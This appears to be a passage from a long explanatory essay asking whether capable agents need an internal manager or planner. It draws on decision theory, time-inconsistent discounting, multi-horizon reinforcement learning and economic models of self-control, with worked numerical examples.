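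Later work relaxes the assumption that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to hidden states and partly random policies. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average, and also proves that memory can be necessary. Suppose two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets with high confidence, such as one where a robot has already rung the doorbell and one where it hasn't. A robot that stores the same thing after both must bet badly after at least one. If the better bet wins at least 90% of the time, and a tenth of test cases involve such a pair of histories, the robot loses at least 4% of the attainable success on average.

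Nayebi also derives what he calls informational modularity. When the tests fall into separate blocks, such as questions about traffic and questions about the battery, a good agent's memory has to preserve the distinctions that matter for each block. One tangled memory could hold all these distinctions, because the proof requires only that they survive somewhere in memory. It doesn't require the separate parts that the word "modularity" suggests.

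Another of his corollaries comes closer to a functional hierarchy. If the best bet depends on a hidden regime, such as whether it is an ordinary day or a festival day, the robot's memory must track the regime wherever it affects which bet is best. If the regime lasts all day, the robot would need a memory that changes slowly while its steering changes quickly. Like the stored subgoal in the flattened robot, that memory could influence every action without belonging to a separate manager.

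### A planner that grows out of reflexes

Even if the theorems don't require a planner, training might still produce one. Ruthenis's *Towards Gears-Level Understanding of Agency* describes how this could happen in a program that learns to play platform games. The program begins with reflexes, such as jumping when a projectile approaches. If the height of its jump varies between levels, it learns to test the jump first and adjust its other reflexes to match. Then the game starts combining abilities. For example, jumping may also fire a shot, so a jump is useful near enemies, harmful near fragile vases and dangerous under spikes. Once there are too many combinations to memorise, the program has to work out new reflexes for itself, and Ruthenis argues that it needs some internal standard of success to do this.

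Trying out new reflexes in the game is risky, so the program benefits from trying them in an internal model. As the model comes to represent the program's actual surroundings, the program can use it to search for sequences of actions. It now has a planner as well as its old reflexes, and the two often favour different actions. At first, the program usually follows the reflexes. But training gives more weight to whichever proves more useful, and the planner leads the program into unfamiliar situations, where planning works better than reflexes. Eventually the planner rewrites or overrides most of the reflexes.

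In Ruthenis's account, something like a manager appears without anyone designing it. The argument that a manager is necessary assumes limited memory, because a large enough policy could contain a suitable reaction to every combination. Ruthenis expects planning to take over and the program to end up as one unified agent, with no lasting division of labour. Several small planners might start up in different places, which Ruthenis offers as a possible origin of subagents, but with enough training one would probably displace the others or they would merge. Ruthenis calls the account highly speculative and its details very likely wrong, so it is best read as a hypothesis about when training would favour a planner.

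The contrary view is that people, the usual model for such stories, have no general planner of this kind. Someone who orders a cake a week before they want to eat it may have learned from others that ordered food arrives, and may vividly imagine nothing except eating the cake. They need not have predicted the delivery and worked backwards to the order, as a planner would. School leavers who choose a university are often doing what people around them do at that age. On this view, cultural evolution has produced much of this far-sighted behaviour, since people copy the habits of those who succeed, and successful habits tend to look goal-directed. Any planning is then in the history of the habit, much as with the wasp.

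The support for this view is mostly introspective, and I find it more convincing for ordering cakes than for designing a new machine. Unfamiliar goals are a better test. Someone with only copied habits should fail when no habit fits, unless they can combine old habits in new ways, and a person who could do that freely would be hard to distinguish from a planner. If the view is right, even human foresight isn't evidence of a planner in the head, let alone a manager.

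### Wholes made of agents

Other accounts are about how several agents form one. In "hierarchical agency", a superagent is a whole composed of subagents, as a state is composed of citizens or a company of departments. The idea applies where it is useful to describe both the whole and its parts as having beliefs and goals. The superagent is "higher" because it is composed of the subagents, and it need not be more powerful than they are. For example, a university's tea appreciation society is higher than its members but far less able to act than any of them.

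A superagent is therefore not a manager. An engineer can remove the robot's manager and keep the controllers, whereas the tea society consists of what its members do together, so removing it would remove that activity too. Hierarchical agency describes an organisation without specifying whether any part of it gives orders. Its supporters would like a mathematical theory that treats wholes and parts as the same kind of object, but they don't yet have one.

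Wentworth came to subagents through economics. Coherence theorems are a common reason for regarding an agent as a single unit with one consistent ranking of outcomes. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* summarises them as the claim that a system is acting like an agent if nobody can pump resources out of it. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview, he recalls comparing these theorems with the efficient market hypothesis, according to which traders can't extract easy money from financial markets either. But a market has many participants with different aims, and he argued that it can be inexploitable without having a single ranking of outcomes.

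For example, suppose two subagents control the robot's route. One judges routes only by punctuality and the other only by their effect on the battery, and either can veto a change.

| Route | Score for punctuality | Score for battery |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 1 |

The committee will switch from C to A, since both members gain, but it won't switch from A to B or from B to A. If it had a single complete ranking, those refusals would mean that A and B were equally good, so C, being worse than A, would also be worse than B. The committee would then switch from C to B, but it refuses because punctuality would suffer, so no single complete ranking fits its choices. Nobody can exploit it by leading it through a circle of switches that leaves it worse off, because it accepts only changes that both members like.

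Wentworth later objected to his own argument on the grounds that the members have a reason to make a deal. Suppose that on half of all days a change of route would add 3 points for punctuality and take 1 from the battery, and that on the other half it would do the reverse. With vetoes, the committee rejects every change and gains nothing. If the members agree in advance to accept both kinds of change, each gains 1 point a day on average. The committee then chooses as if it were maximising the sum of the two scores, which is how a single agent would behave.

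In principle, neither the committee nor the deal requires a manager. A committee with vetoes has no chair, and a committee with a deal can be one policy with one ranking. But each member would like to break the deal when it is the one losing. If the members keep their vetoes, something has to hold them to the agreement. A part with the power to override them could do this, as could a design that removes the vetoes once the members have agreed.

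### Subagents that need managing

Among these accounts, the best case for a manager starts from parts that pursue their own goals. Suppose a person wants caffeine, which triggers a subagent whose goal is to get coffee. The coffee machine is broken, so the person settles for tea. A subagent that really pursued coffee would resist the change and might interfere with whatever was fetching the tea. The parent process that started the subagent therefore needs a way to control it, such as limiting what it can do, requiring regular reports, or shutting it down. The parent wouldn't need this control if it could rely on its subagents to cooperate.

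If an agent consists of parts like this that don't cooperate on their own, it does seem to need a manager to maintain its long-term aims. But that need arises because the parts are themselves agents. An ordinary option in a robot has no stake in finishing, so it doesn't resist when another part stops it early.

Human minds may not contain such subagents either. One reply to the coffee story is that strategic thinking occupies most of the higher brain, so a person can do only one piece of it at a time. On this view, there is one planner whose current goal changes. Goals compete to become the current one through simple associations with expected reward, without plans of their own. Defenders of the reply admit that the evidence from neuroscience is indirect. Their opponents point to self-deception and to the experience of conflicting drives at bedtime, when tiredness and tomorrow's work make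 a person want to sleep but dread of tomorrow makes them want to stay up. Both sides can accept that such drives act at the same time, but they disagree about how much planning each drive does.

The single planner with a changeable goal resembles the flattened robot, whose stored subgoal someone could overwrite from "bridge" to "charger". It can plan without a manager, but nothing protects its long-term goal from being replaced. For example, someone trying to save money may feel an urge to order a pizza very quickly, before the price comes to mind. The same planner that was working on saving now has pizza as its goal, so the urge can be explained without a second, hidden planner. Ordering quickly serves the new goal because it leaves less time for saving to become the goal again.

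## Why do short and long horizons pull one agent in different directions?

The delivery robot can switch from preferring the customer to preferring the charger during the afternoon, even if the battery, parcel and traffic are all exactly as it predicted. This happens because of how it discounts delayed rewards, and averaging a short horizon with a long one is enough to cause the switch.

### When a plan survives the passing of time

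Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, described a person who has a fixed stock of goods, plans how much to consume at each future date, and is free to reconsider later. He concluded that this person generally won't keep to the plan, even if they correctly predict their future desires and means.

In Strotz's model, the weight a person gives a future pleasure depends on how far away it is, so the weights change as time passes. The person keeps to the original plan only if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same, and Strotz proved that this happens only with a constant discount rate. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, someone in 1956 gives 1957 a weight of 0.9 and 1958 a weight of 0.81. A year later the weights are 1 and 0.9. The ratio is the same, so the person divides consumption between the two years as planned.

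Impatience alone therefore doesn't make an agent inconsistent. An agent that halves the value of a reward for every day of delay will pass up a lot of good things, but it never changes how it ranks two dated rewards. Weights that depend on the calendar date don't make an agent inconsistent either. If Strotz gives extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday, that weight stays the same as the day approaches.

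The best-known kind of discounting that does cause reversals is hyperbolic:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

Here $V$ is the present value of a reward of size $A$ after a delay $D$, and $k$ determines how steeply the value falls. With $k = 1$ per day, the first day of waiting halves a reward's value, while the eleventh reduces the remaining value by only about 8%. Suppose the agent can have 70 on one day or 100 two days later. Ten days before the smaller reward is available, the two are worth 6.4 and 7.7, so the agent prefers to wait for the 100. On the day the smaller reward is available, they are worth 70 and 33.3, so it takes the 70. Its preference switches a little under four days before that day.

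Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, cite many experiments in which people, monkeys, rats and pigeons discounted hyperbolically. But the evidence on people is mixed. Jackson and Yariv (2011, final version 2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, note that many subjects look consistent in very simple laboratory choices, while models that assume people are inconsistent fit real saving and exercise habits well.

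A hyperbolic curve can also be justified. Suppose a promised reward has some fixed chance per day of falling through. An agent that knows this chance should discount at a constant rate, but one that doesn't has to average over the possible values. Fedus and colleagues, following a 1998 paper by Peter Sozou, show that one plausible distribution of those values gives exactly $1/(1+kD)$.

This justifies the curve but not the reversal. In an example from Fedus and colleagues, a stranger offers someone $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow, and many people would take the million. If the choice, still made today, is between $1 million in 365 days and $1.1 million in 366, many would wait the extra day. If the offer still stands on day 365, the stranger looks more reliable than before, and someone who takes that into account will still wait for the larger sum. The reversal happens only if they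 apply the original curve again, as if the offer were new.

### Mixing two horizons

An agent made up of several parts can also reverse its ranking even if no part ever reverses its own. Suppose an agent has an impatient part with a daily discount factor of 0.5 and a patient part with a factor of 0.99, and it values each option by averaging the two parts' valuations. The choice is again between 70 on one day and 100 two days later.

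| When the agent compares | Impatient part (70 / 100) | Patient part (70 / 100) | Average (70 / 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days ahead | 0.07 / 0.02 | 63.3 / 88.6 | 31.7 / 44.3 |
| One day ahead | 35 / 12.5 | 69.3 / 97.0 | 52.2 / 54.8 |
| On the day | 70 / 25 | 70 / 98.0 | 70 / 61.5 |

The impatient part favours the 70 in every row and the patient part favours the 100. The agent as a whole prefers to wait for the 100 until the day the 70 becomes available, and then takes the 70. On that day the impatient part favours the 70 by 45 points, which is more than the 28 points by which the patient part favours the 100. Ten days earlier the impatient part's margin is only 0.04, because it halves with each day of delay, while the patient part's margin is still 25.

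This example matches the robot's afternoon if each "day" is a quarter of an hour. At three o'clock, charging is ten steps away, at half past five, and is worth 70. The delivery comes two steps later and is worth 100. The two parts needn't be separate components, since a flat policy that ranks its options by the averaged value will reverse its preference in the same way.

Jackson and Yariv prove that this happens with any fixed weights, as long as at least two members with different discount factors count for something and all of them value a given day's consumption alike. The further ahead the group looks, the more its ranking resembles that of its most patient member. In the example, the group multiplies value by 0.745 for the first day of delay but by 0.989 for the eleventh. With many members whose discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is exactly a hyperbola with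 $k = 1$:

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^{D}\, d\gamma = \frac{1}{1+D}$$

A hyperbolic discounter could be made up of many parts that each discount consistently over time. Its discount curve doesn't prove this, because uncertainty about risk produces the same curve in an agent with no parts.

### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

A designer could prevent reversals by giving the whole agent a single compromise discount factor, such as 0.745, the average of 0.5 and 0.99, which would keep its ranking fixed. But suppose the agent can change its plan to gain 54 points today, lose 150 tomorrow and gain 100 the day after.

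- For the impatient part, the change is worth 54 − 75 + 25 = 4 points.
- For the patient part, it is worth about 54 − 148.5 + 98 = 3.5 points.
- At the compromise factor, it is worth about 54 − 111.8 + 55.5 = −2.3 points.

The agent turns down a change that both of its parts favour. Jackson and Yariv construct cases like this one to prove that, under certain conditions, every compromise fails.

- Each member has a constant discount factor between 0 and 1 and a smooth utility function that rises with each period's consumption.
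- The members all share one stream of consumption, as the parts of a single agent do.
- A smooth group utility function ranks the possible streams.
- The group respects unanimity, so if every member prefers one stream to another, the group does too.
- The group is time-consistent, which Jackson and Yariv define as two requirements. Delaying two streams equally must not change their ranking, and periods in which the streams are identical must not affect it.

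If the members all have different discount factors, a group that meets these conditions must rank streams exactly as one of its members does, whom Jackson and Yariv call a dictator. Different groups may have different dictators. Members who share a discount factor can still average their utilities, so the problem comes only from differences in patience. The problem also requires more than two periods, since with two the group could use the averaged discount factor. In *Collective Time Preferences*, an early abstract of the work, Jackson and Yariv apply the result to individuals and conclude that a decision maker with several "personalities" must be time-inconsistent.

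This is the strongest formal argument for a ruling part. Other arguments for a manager assume limited memory or parts that misbehave. This one assumes perfectly consistent parts and unlimited computation, yet the group must still either reverse its rankings, turn down changes that all its members favour, or follow one member alone.

But the dictator in the theorem is a ranking, which need not be a component of the agent. A flat policy with a single discount factor of 0.99 meets all the conditions. The dictator also need not be the patient part. An agent ruled by its impatient part would be just as consistent, and would take the 70 every time.

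In *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*, Milgrom (2024) proves a similar result that applies directly to policies in a Markov decision process. A policy is efficient if no alternative is better for some members and worse for none. If every state can follow every other, the members all have different discount factors, and the policy depends only on the state, then any efficient policy is a favourite policy of one member.

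Milgrom also explains that recording the date in the state avoids the result by making an efficient compromise possible. Such a compromise would favour impatient members at early dates and patient ones later, which a policy can't do if it depends only on recurring states. The delivery robot's state includes the time of day, so Milgrom's theorem doesn't apply to it during a single afternoon.

### Letting the weights shift

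Jackson and Yariv's theorem has the same gap. *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice* (Millner and Heal, 2018) distinguishes three properties that are easy to confuse.

- **Stationarity** concerns rankings made at one moment. If the agent prefers 100 in two days to 70 now, it also prefers 100 in twelve days to 70 in ten.
- **Time invariance** means that the agent applies the same ranking afresh at every date, counting delays from that date.
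- **Time consistency** means that tomorrow's ranking of the remaining options agrees with the ranking the agent gives them today.

Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Jackson and Yariv build in time invariance by giving the group the same utility function at every date, so their definition of time consistency amounts to stationarity together with time invariance. A group whose members have different discount factors can't be stationary unless one member dictates. Without a dictator, it therefore can't have both time invariance and time consistency, but it can keep consistency by giving up invariance.

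To do so, the group has to change its members' weights over time. Let $w_i(0)$ be member $i$'s weight at the start and $\delta_i$ that member's discount factor. Millner and Heal prove that a group that maximises a weighted sum of its members' utilities stays time-consistent if and only if the weights after $\tau$ days are

$$w_i(\tau) = \frac{w_i(0)\,\delta_i^{\tau}}{\sum_j w_j(0)\,\delta_j^{\tau}}$$

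Suppose the two parts start with equal weights ten days before the choice. By the day of the choice, the impatient part's weight has fallen to about 0.1%. The agent values the 70 at 70 and the 100 at 97.9, so it waits for the 100, as planned. To do this, it needs only a fixed rule and a count of the days since it started, much like the step count the flattened robot keeps in memory.

The impatient part still has some influence. If the same choice comes up on the first day, when the weights are equal, the agent takes the 70. But it no longer makes patient plans that it later abandons. The impatient part's influence also fades with time, and in the long run the most patient part almost entirely determines what the agent chooses.

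Bargaining once has the same effect. Millner and Heal imagine twins, impatient Ada and patient Bertha, who inherit a fortune on their 60th birthday. A planner gives each of them half. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of her share. A time-invariant planner would see two sisters with equal claims and unequal savings, and move some of Bertha's money to Ada. A time-consistent planner would keep the original division. Millner and Heal expect most people to find the second planner fairer, though they consider time invariance a more realistic assumption for successive generations, where different people make each decision.

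The parts of one agent can't always divide things as the twins do, because the robot can't be at the charger and the customer's door at once. They can still agree on one plan for the whole afternoon. Keeping to the plan that was best under the starting weights leads to the same choices as shifting the weights by the formula. Time invariance fails in both cases, because the agent never re-ranks its options with the original weights.

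As with the deal between the subagents that choose the robot's route, something has to hold the parts to the plan. A program whose weights follow a fixed rule needs no ruling part, because its parts can't reopen the bargain. If they can, the impatient one gains by doing so on the day, when equal weights would get it the 70. Jackson and Yariv conclude that a group without a dictator must either expect reversals or use some device that commits it in advance. The theorem is therefore an argument for commitment, and a manager with the power to override is only one way to provide it.

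Experiments haven't settled how real groups behave. Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory subjects to choose for others with assigned discount factors. About three quarters of the subjects showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent by the study's definition. Millner and Heal object that nobody in the experiment had to return to an earlier decision, so it tested stationarity, not whether people abandon their plans. They also cite Adams and colleagues' 2014 study of household spending, which found considerable support for a model that amounts to shifting weights.

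### Machines that learn over several horizons

Reinforcement-learning programs normally use one discount factor, partly because it lets them learn a state's value from the next state's value. Hyperbolic discounting can't be broken into single steps this way. With $k = 1$, one delay of ten steps divides a reward's value by 11, but ten successive delays of one step would divide it by 1,024.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, avoided this problem by using many small learners. Each learned values with its own constant discount factor, drawn evenly from the range between 0 and 1, and the learners then voted on the whole agent's action. To measure how the agent discounted, they offered it two levers with different rewards and adjusted one delay until the agent chose both equally often. Under constant-rate discounting,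 a day added to one delay must be matched by a day added to the other to keep the balance. In the simulations, the balancing delay grew in proportion to the ratio of the rewards, as it does under hyperbolic discounting.

An agent like this should show the reversal. With rewards of 70 and 100 and $k = 1$, it would wait at most 0.4 days longer for the 100 if the 70 were available at once, but up to 4.7 days longer if the 70 were ten days away. So if the 100 came two days after the 70, the agent would prefer the 100 ten days ahead, then switch to the 70 once it was available. Since the vote gives each learner the same weight every time, nothing makes the agent keep its earlier preference.

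Fedus and colleagues brought the idea to deep learning. Their network estimates the value of each action under many discount factors and combines the estimates in a weighted sum that approximates hyperbolic discounting. They tested it in a simple environment where the agent picks one of several paths. Longer paths have larger rewards, but also a greater chance that an unknown daily risk ends the journey. The hyperbolic agent estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single discount factor. But a single factor of 0.975 was enough to pick the best path. The agent also chooses only once, at the start, so the experiment couldn't reveal a reversal.

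Fedus and colleagues' hyperbolic agent beat a strong standard program on 14 of 19 Atari video games. They then built a version that learned values over the same horizons but chose its actions using one fixed discount factor, and it did nearly as well. Most of the benefit therefore came from learning about many horizons rather than from acting on a mixture of them. An agent of this kind can predict rewards over many horizons without reversals, because it uses only one discount factor to choose its actions.

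Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, let the mixture change. Their agent keeps a separate table of values for each discount factor, and a small network decides how much weight each table gets in each state. The network's training target is the total undiscounted reward. On three successive grid-world tasks, the agent collected 36 to 40 points per episode in every run, comparable to the best single discount factor for each task, without an engineer having to choose that factor in advance.

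Unlike Millner and Heal's weights, which change with elapsed time, these change with the agent's situation, so they don't guarantee consistent preferences. The training target does favour consistency because it doesn't discount rewards, so 100 is better than 70 at any distance. A mixture that matched the target exactly would never reverse its preference, but the match in the experiments was rough. On the last task, five of the runs gave most of the weight to discount factors that performed worse on their own. Samiei and colleagues also didn't test whether the agent's ranking of two rewards changes as the rewards come closer.

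## Does self-control take a separate planner?

People often see a reversal of their preferences coming and take steps to prevent it. Christmas clubs, which held members' savings until December, paid no interest for many years. An ordinary savings account paid interest and allowed withdrawals at any time, so according to the usual theory of consumer choice, nobody should have joined a club. Members apparently joined because the clubs made the money harder to spend.

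Choices alone don't show that a person contains a separate planner. Some economists model a person as two parts, one that wants to save and one that wants to spend. But a single agent with an unusual utility function can make the same choices, and so can a series of selves that bargain with each other with none in charge. Brain studies can test the division more directly, and they support only part of it.

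### A planner and many doers

In *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, Shefrin and Thaler (1978) used Christmas clubs to argue that economists should treat a person as an organisation. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) counts the model, published in 1981, among Thaler's contributions to economics. The Academy describes the self-control problem as people failing to carry out their best plan even when they can work it out.

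The organisation has one planner and a separate "doer" for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about that spending. If the first doer could borrow freely, it would borrow against the person's entire future income and spend everything at once. The planner spends nothing, but its utility depends on how satisfied all the doers are, so it wants to leave something for the later ones.

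The planner has two ways to get this result. It can impose rules that limit what a doer can do, such as a ban on borrowing or an annuity that fixes the spending in each period. It can also change what a doer wants, for instance by making it feel guilty about spending. With enough guilt, the doer chooses to stop spending before the money runs out. But guilt also makes the doer enjoy its purchases less. The planner therefore adds guilt only until the loss to the present doer equals the gain to later doers, who will have more money left and need less guilt.

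Rules avoid that loss, but they usually require outside help and work badly in exceptional cases. Shefrin and Thaler compare the planner's choice to that of a bank owner who used to interview loan applicants in person. After hiring someone equally good at judging applicants, the owner may still replace the interviews with a fixed scoring formula, because the employee doesn't keep the profits and may become careless. The doer, like the employee, has the wrong incentives rather than too little skill.

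Like the robot's manager, this planner has a long horizon and influences short-sighted parts. It influences them differently, by changing the doer's options or rewards in advance and leaving the final action to the doer.

The model doesn't settle whether the planner is a real component. Shefrin and Thaler assume only that people behave *as if* they had two sets of preferences. Yet they also endorse Donald McIntosh's 1969 argument that self-control makes no sense unless the mind has several partly independent sources of energy. An "as if" model can't establish that claim, because it is about what is inside a person.

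In the theory, the planner also determines whose preferences count. Suppose a man has to shop for dinner at three o'clock, when he wants fish, but he knows that by dinner time he will want meat. Knowing this gives him no reason to buy fish unless his earlier preference is in some sense the right one. Shefrin and Thaler assume that the planner's ranking is the right one, but this would be the same assumption in a model without a planner.

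### Two selves, one optimisation problem

Fudenberg and Levine (2006), in *A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control*, generalized the idea and proved a result that weakens the case for two parts. Their model has a patient long-run self and a new short-run self in each period. Both enjoy the same things in the present, but the short-run self ignores the future.

Each period has two phases. First, the long-run self may change the short-run self's preferences, which lowers present utility for both. Then the short-run self chooses the action it now likes best. The long-run self never acts on the world directly, and it can't commit at the start to a plan for the whole future.

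Let $C(y,a)$ be the smallest loss of utility that will get the short-run self to choose action $a$ in state $y$. Fudenberg and Levine prove that the two selves end up choosing as a single agent would if it maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \delta^{t}\,\big[u(y_t,a_t) - C(y_t,a_t)\big]$$

where $u$ is the utility of the action without any self-control and $\delta$ is the long-run self's discount factor. The proof requires that self-control always costs something and that the long-run self can get any action at some price. (The second condition may fail in addiction.) It also assumes that utility varies continuously with the situation and that the long-run self can settle a tie at almost no cost.

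For example, suppose a person chooses between 70 on one day and 100 two days later. Assume that the patient self has a daily discount factor of 0.99 and that resisting a reward reduces utility by half the reward's value.

| When the agent decides | Value of the 70 | Value of the 100 | Cost of self-control | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten days ahead, with a way to commit | 63.3 | 88.6 | 0 | 100 |
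| On the day | 70 | 98.0 | 35 | 70 |

On the day, waiting is worth 98 − 35 = 63, so the agent takes the 70. Ten days earlier, neither reward is available yet and the short-run self is indifferent, so committing to the 100 takes no effort. The agent's choices switch as they would under hyperbolic discounting, but the long-run self prefers to wait throughout. It gives in on the day because the effort of resisting outweighs the gain from waiting.

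Fudenberg and Levine's model also explains why an agent might keep its savings where it can't reach them quickly. If one short-run self withdraws the money and a later one spends it, the person saves as much as someone with no self-control problem, because the self that withdraws the money gets no pleasure from spending it and is easy to control. But the present self can spend unexpected cash at once, and the model predicts that people will spend small windfalls entirely.

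If there are finitely many states and actions, the single-agent version is a Markov decision process with reward $u - C$, where the term $C$ replaces the planner. By the theorem on flat policies, some memoryless flat policy is therefore optimal. Fudenberg and Levine present the single-agent version as a convenience, since a single optimisation problem is easier to solve than a game, and they accept that the model can describe one self with two interacting subsystems.

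A completely short-sighted self also makes the model too sensitive to timing. In the example, if the 70 arrived one period after the decision, the short-run self would not care about it and there would be no temptation. How much self-control the agent needs would then depend on whether a period lasts a day or a minute. The delivery robot decides 20 times a second, so a completely short-sighted part of it would ignore anything more than a twentieth of a second away. Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, show that this sensitivity disappears if the short-run self cares a little about the future. They also add a variable for how much self-control the person has used recently, because resisting temptation may be harder after a long day of doing so. A flat policy could handle this by including one more number in the state.

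### The cost of having cake on the menu

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, did without the second self from the beginning. Their agent makes two choices. In the morning it chooses a menu, for example by picking a restaurant, and at lunchtime it chooses a dish from that menu. The value of a menu $A$ is

$$U(A) = \max_{x \in A}\,[u(x) + v(x)] - \max_{y \in A} v(y)$$

Here $u(x)$ is how good dish $x$ is when it is the only one available, and $v(x)$ is how tempting it is. At lunchtime the agent chooses the dish with the highest $u(x) + v(x)$. The cost of self-control is the difference in $v$ between the most tempting dish on the menu and the one the agent chooses.

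Suppose salad has $u = 10$ and $v = 0$, and cake has $u = 6$ and $v = 3$.

| Menu | Dish chosen | $u + v$ for that dish | Highest $v$ on the menu | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad only | Salad | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Salad and cake | Salad | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Cake only | Cake | 9 | 3 | 6 |

The agent eats salad whether or not there is cake, but having to resist the cake makes the menu worth 3 points less. In the morning it would give up up to 3 points to go somewhere without cake. If the cake were more tempting, with $v = 5$, its total would be 11 and the agent would eat it. The menu with both dishes would then be worth 6, the same as a menu with cake alone.

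Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking of menus fits this formula if and only if it satisfies four axioms. Three are standard: the ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and mixing two menus with the same third menu in the same proportions doesn't change which is better. The fourth, called set betweenness, requires that if menu $A$ is at least as good as menu $B$, the combined menu is no better than $A$ and no worse than $B$. An agent without temptation would rank the combined menu equal to $A$, since the agent could ignore everything in $B$. Set betweenness excludes some plausible kinds of temptation, such as when each extra cake at a buffet makes the others harder to resist.

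The agent's preferences don't change between morning and lunchtime, so it isn't time-inconsistent. It avoids restaurants with cake because it correctly expects the cake to be unpleasant to resist. Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) argue in *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice* that in finite settings their model covers everything time-inconsistent agents do and also allows for successful self-control. If so, a reversal in someone's choices doesn't prove that their preferences changed.

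However, the formula still contains two rankings. Bénabou and Pycia (2002), in *Dynamic inconsistency and self-control*, point out that the conflict remains, but now occurs at a single date, when the agent wants one thing and chooses another, rather than between two dates. They show that a planner and a doer who disagree about what to eat for lunch would produce the same ranking of menus.

In their game, the doer cares only about $v$ and the planner about $u + v$. Each spends effort to get its way, and its chance of winning is its share of the total effort. With the original numbers, the doer gains 3 points if cake wins, and the planner gains only 1 if salad wins (10 against 9). In equilibrium the doer spends 9/16 of a point on the fight and the planner 3/16, so the agent eats cake three times out of four. In the morning, the expected value of lunch by the standard of $u$ is

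$$\tfrac14 \times 10 + \tfrac34 \times 6 = 7$$

This equals the value from Gul and Pesendorfer's formula, and Bénabou and Pycia prove that the two agree for every menu, provided the person ignores the effort of the fight when choosing in the morning. Someone who sees only which restaurants a person picks therefore can't tell the two models apart. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the presence of cake lowers the restaurant's value by 3 points because resisting it is unpleasant, while in Bénabou and Pycia's it does so because the person will probably eat it.

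At lunch, Gul and Pesendorfer's agent always eats the salad, while the divided agent usually eats the cake, so this choice distinguishes the two models. But eating cake three times out of four would not show that a person has a planner, because Bénabou and Pycia first derive the same odds from an agent that sometimes just loses control. A flat policy can also choose at random with those odds.

The game does suggest why temptation varies when the menu stays the same. If the smell of baking doubles the effectiveness of the doer's effort, the odds of eating cake rise from 3:1 to 6:1. A single agent could include the smell in its state and change its odds in the same way, so this prediction doesn't require two parts either.

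### Bargaining without a ruler

The planner and the long-run self each look after the whole future and can influence the parts that don't. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks self-control can arise without any such part. In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), he compares a person to a population of bargaining agents and rejects the comparison with a chain of command. The agents are the person's successive selves, each of which is in charge for a while and wants later ones to cooperate.

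Their main tool is the personal rule, such as "no doughnuts". One doughnut has almost no effect on anyone's weight, so on any given day it seems worth eating. A rule links the days, so breaking it today seems to put the whole diet at risk. Shefrin and Thaler describe this as a bet with oneself.

Suppose a hyperbolic discounter with $k = 1$ per day can take 60 today or 100 tomorrow, and faces the same choice on each of the next three days. For today's choice alone, taking the 60 is worth 60 and waiting is worth 50. The table gives the total value of all four choices, as judged today.

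| Today | Next three days | Total value today |
|---|---|---|
| Take the 60 | Wait each time | 138.3 |
| Wait | Wait each time | 128.3 |
| Take the 60 | Take the 60 each time | 125.0 |
| Wait | Take the 60 each time | 115.0 |

Today's self gains 10 points by taking the 60, whatever the later selves do. Each later self is in the same position, so they all take the 60, even though today's self would prefer that they all wait. The four outcomes are ranked as in a prisoner's dilemma. If the person believes that a lapse today will lead to lapses on the following days, only the second and third rows are possible. Waiting is then worth 128.3 and lapsing 125, so the person waits. The discount curve hasn't changed, and no part of the person has gained the power to overrule another.

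One objection is that a lapse today doesn't force anyone to lapse tomorrow. Shefrin and Thaler suggest that restraint may become easier with practice and that such habits may break easily, in which case a single lapse matters. In *Willpower and personal rules*, Bénabou and Tirole (2004) propose that people forget what they felt on past occasions and have to infer how much willpower they have from their own behaviour. A lapse lowers their estimate of their willpower, which weakens their restraint the next time. Someone who knew their own willpower exactly would learn nothing from a lapse, so they wouldn't have this reason to keep the rule.

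Bénabou and Tirole's theory also predicts that people achieve less self-control if outsiders have restrained them before. This makes sense if years of dieting under supervision reveal little about how someone behaves alone. But rules can become too strict, as in Bénabou and Tirole's examples of miserliness and workaholism. *A Selectionist Model of the Ego* (2006) treats compulsiveness as a side effect of the most effective way to make one's choices consistent.

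A personal rule requires a record of past behaviour and a prediction that depends on that record. A flat policy with memory could have both, much as the flattened robot keeps its current subgoal. A personal rule can therefore supply commitment, as can a manager with the power to override. By Jackson and Yariv's theorem, a group without a dictator needs such commitment to avoid reversals.

Even if a mind contains a planner, it may not be in charge. *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* describes a default planning subagent that works alongside "protectors", which keep the person out of situations they regard as unacceptable. Any protector can overrule the planner, so the planner may see that a protector's habit is doing harm and still be unable to stop it. This mind has a separate planner but poor self-control, so a planner doesn't help with self-control unless it also has some power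 over the other subagents.

A related argument, from an online discussion of conflicts between preferences, is that a far-sighted motive can gain that power without starting with it. For example, someone got drunk at a party last night and can't work this morning. They have a short-sighted motive to drink and a far-sighted one to get things done. In the morning, the far-sighted motive has a reason to weaken its rival, for instance by committing to stay sober at the next party. The short-sighted motive has little reason to resist, since it doesn't care about next week. If this happens often enough, the far-sighted motive should win.

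Fudenberg and Levine's model makes this asymmetry precise. Their short-run self is indifferent to decisions that affect only the future, so the long-run self can influence those decisions with almost no loss of utility. The impatient part in the earlier example would also barely resist, since ten days ahead it hardly cares which reward it gets.

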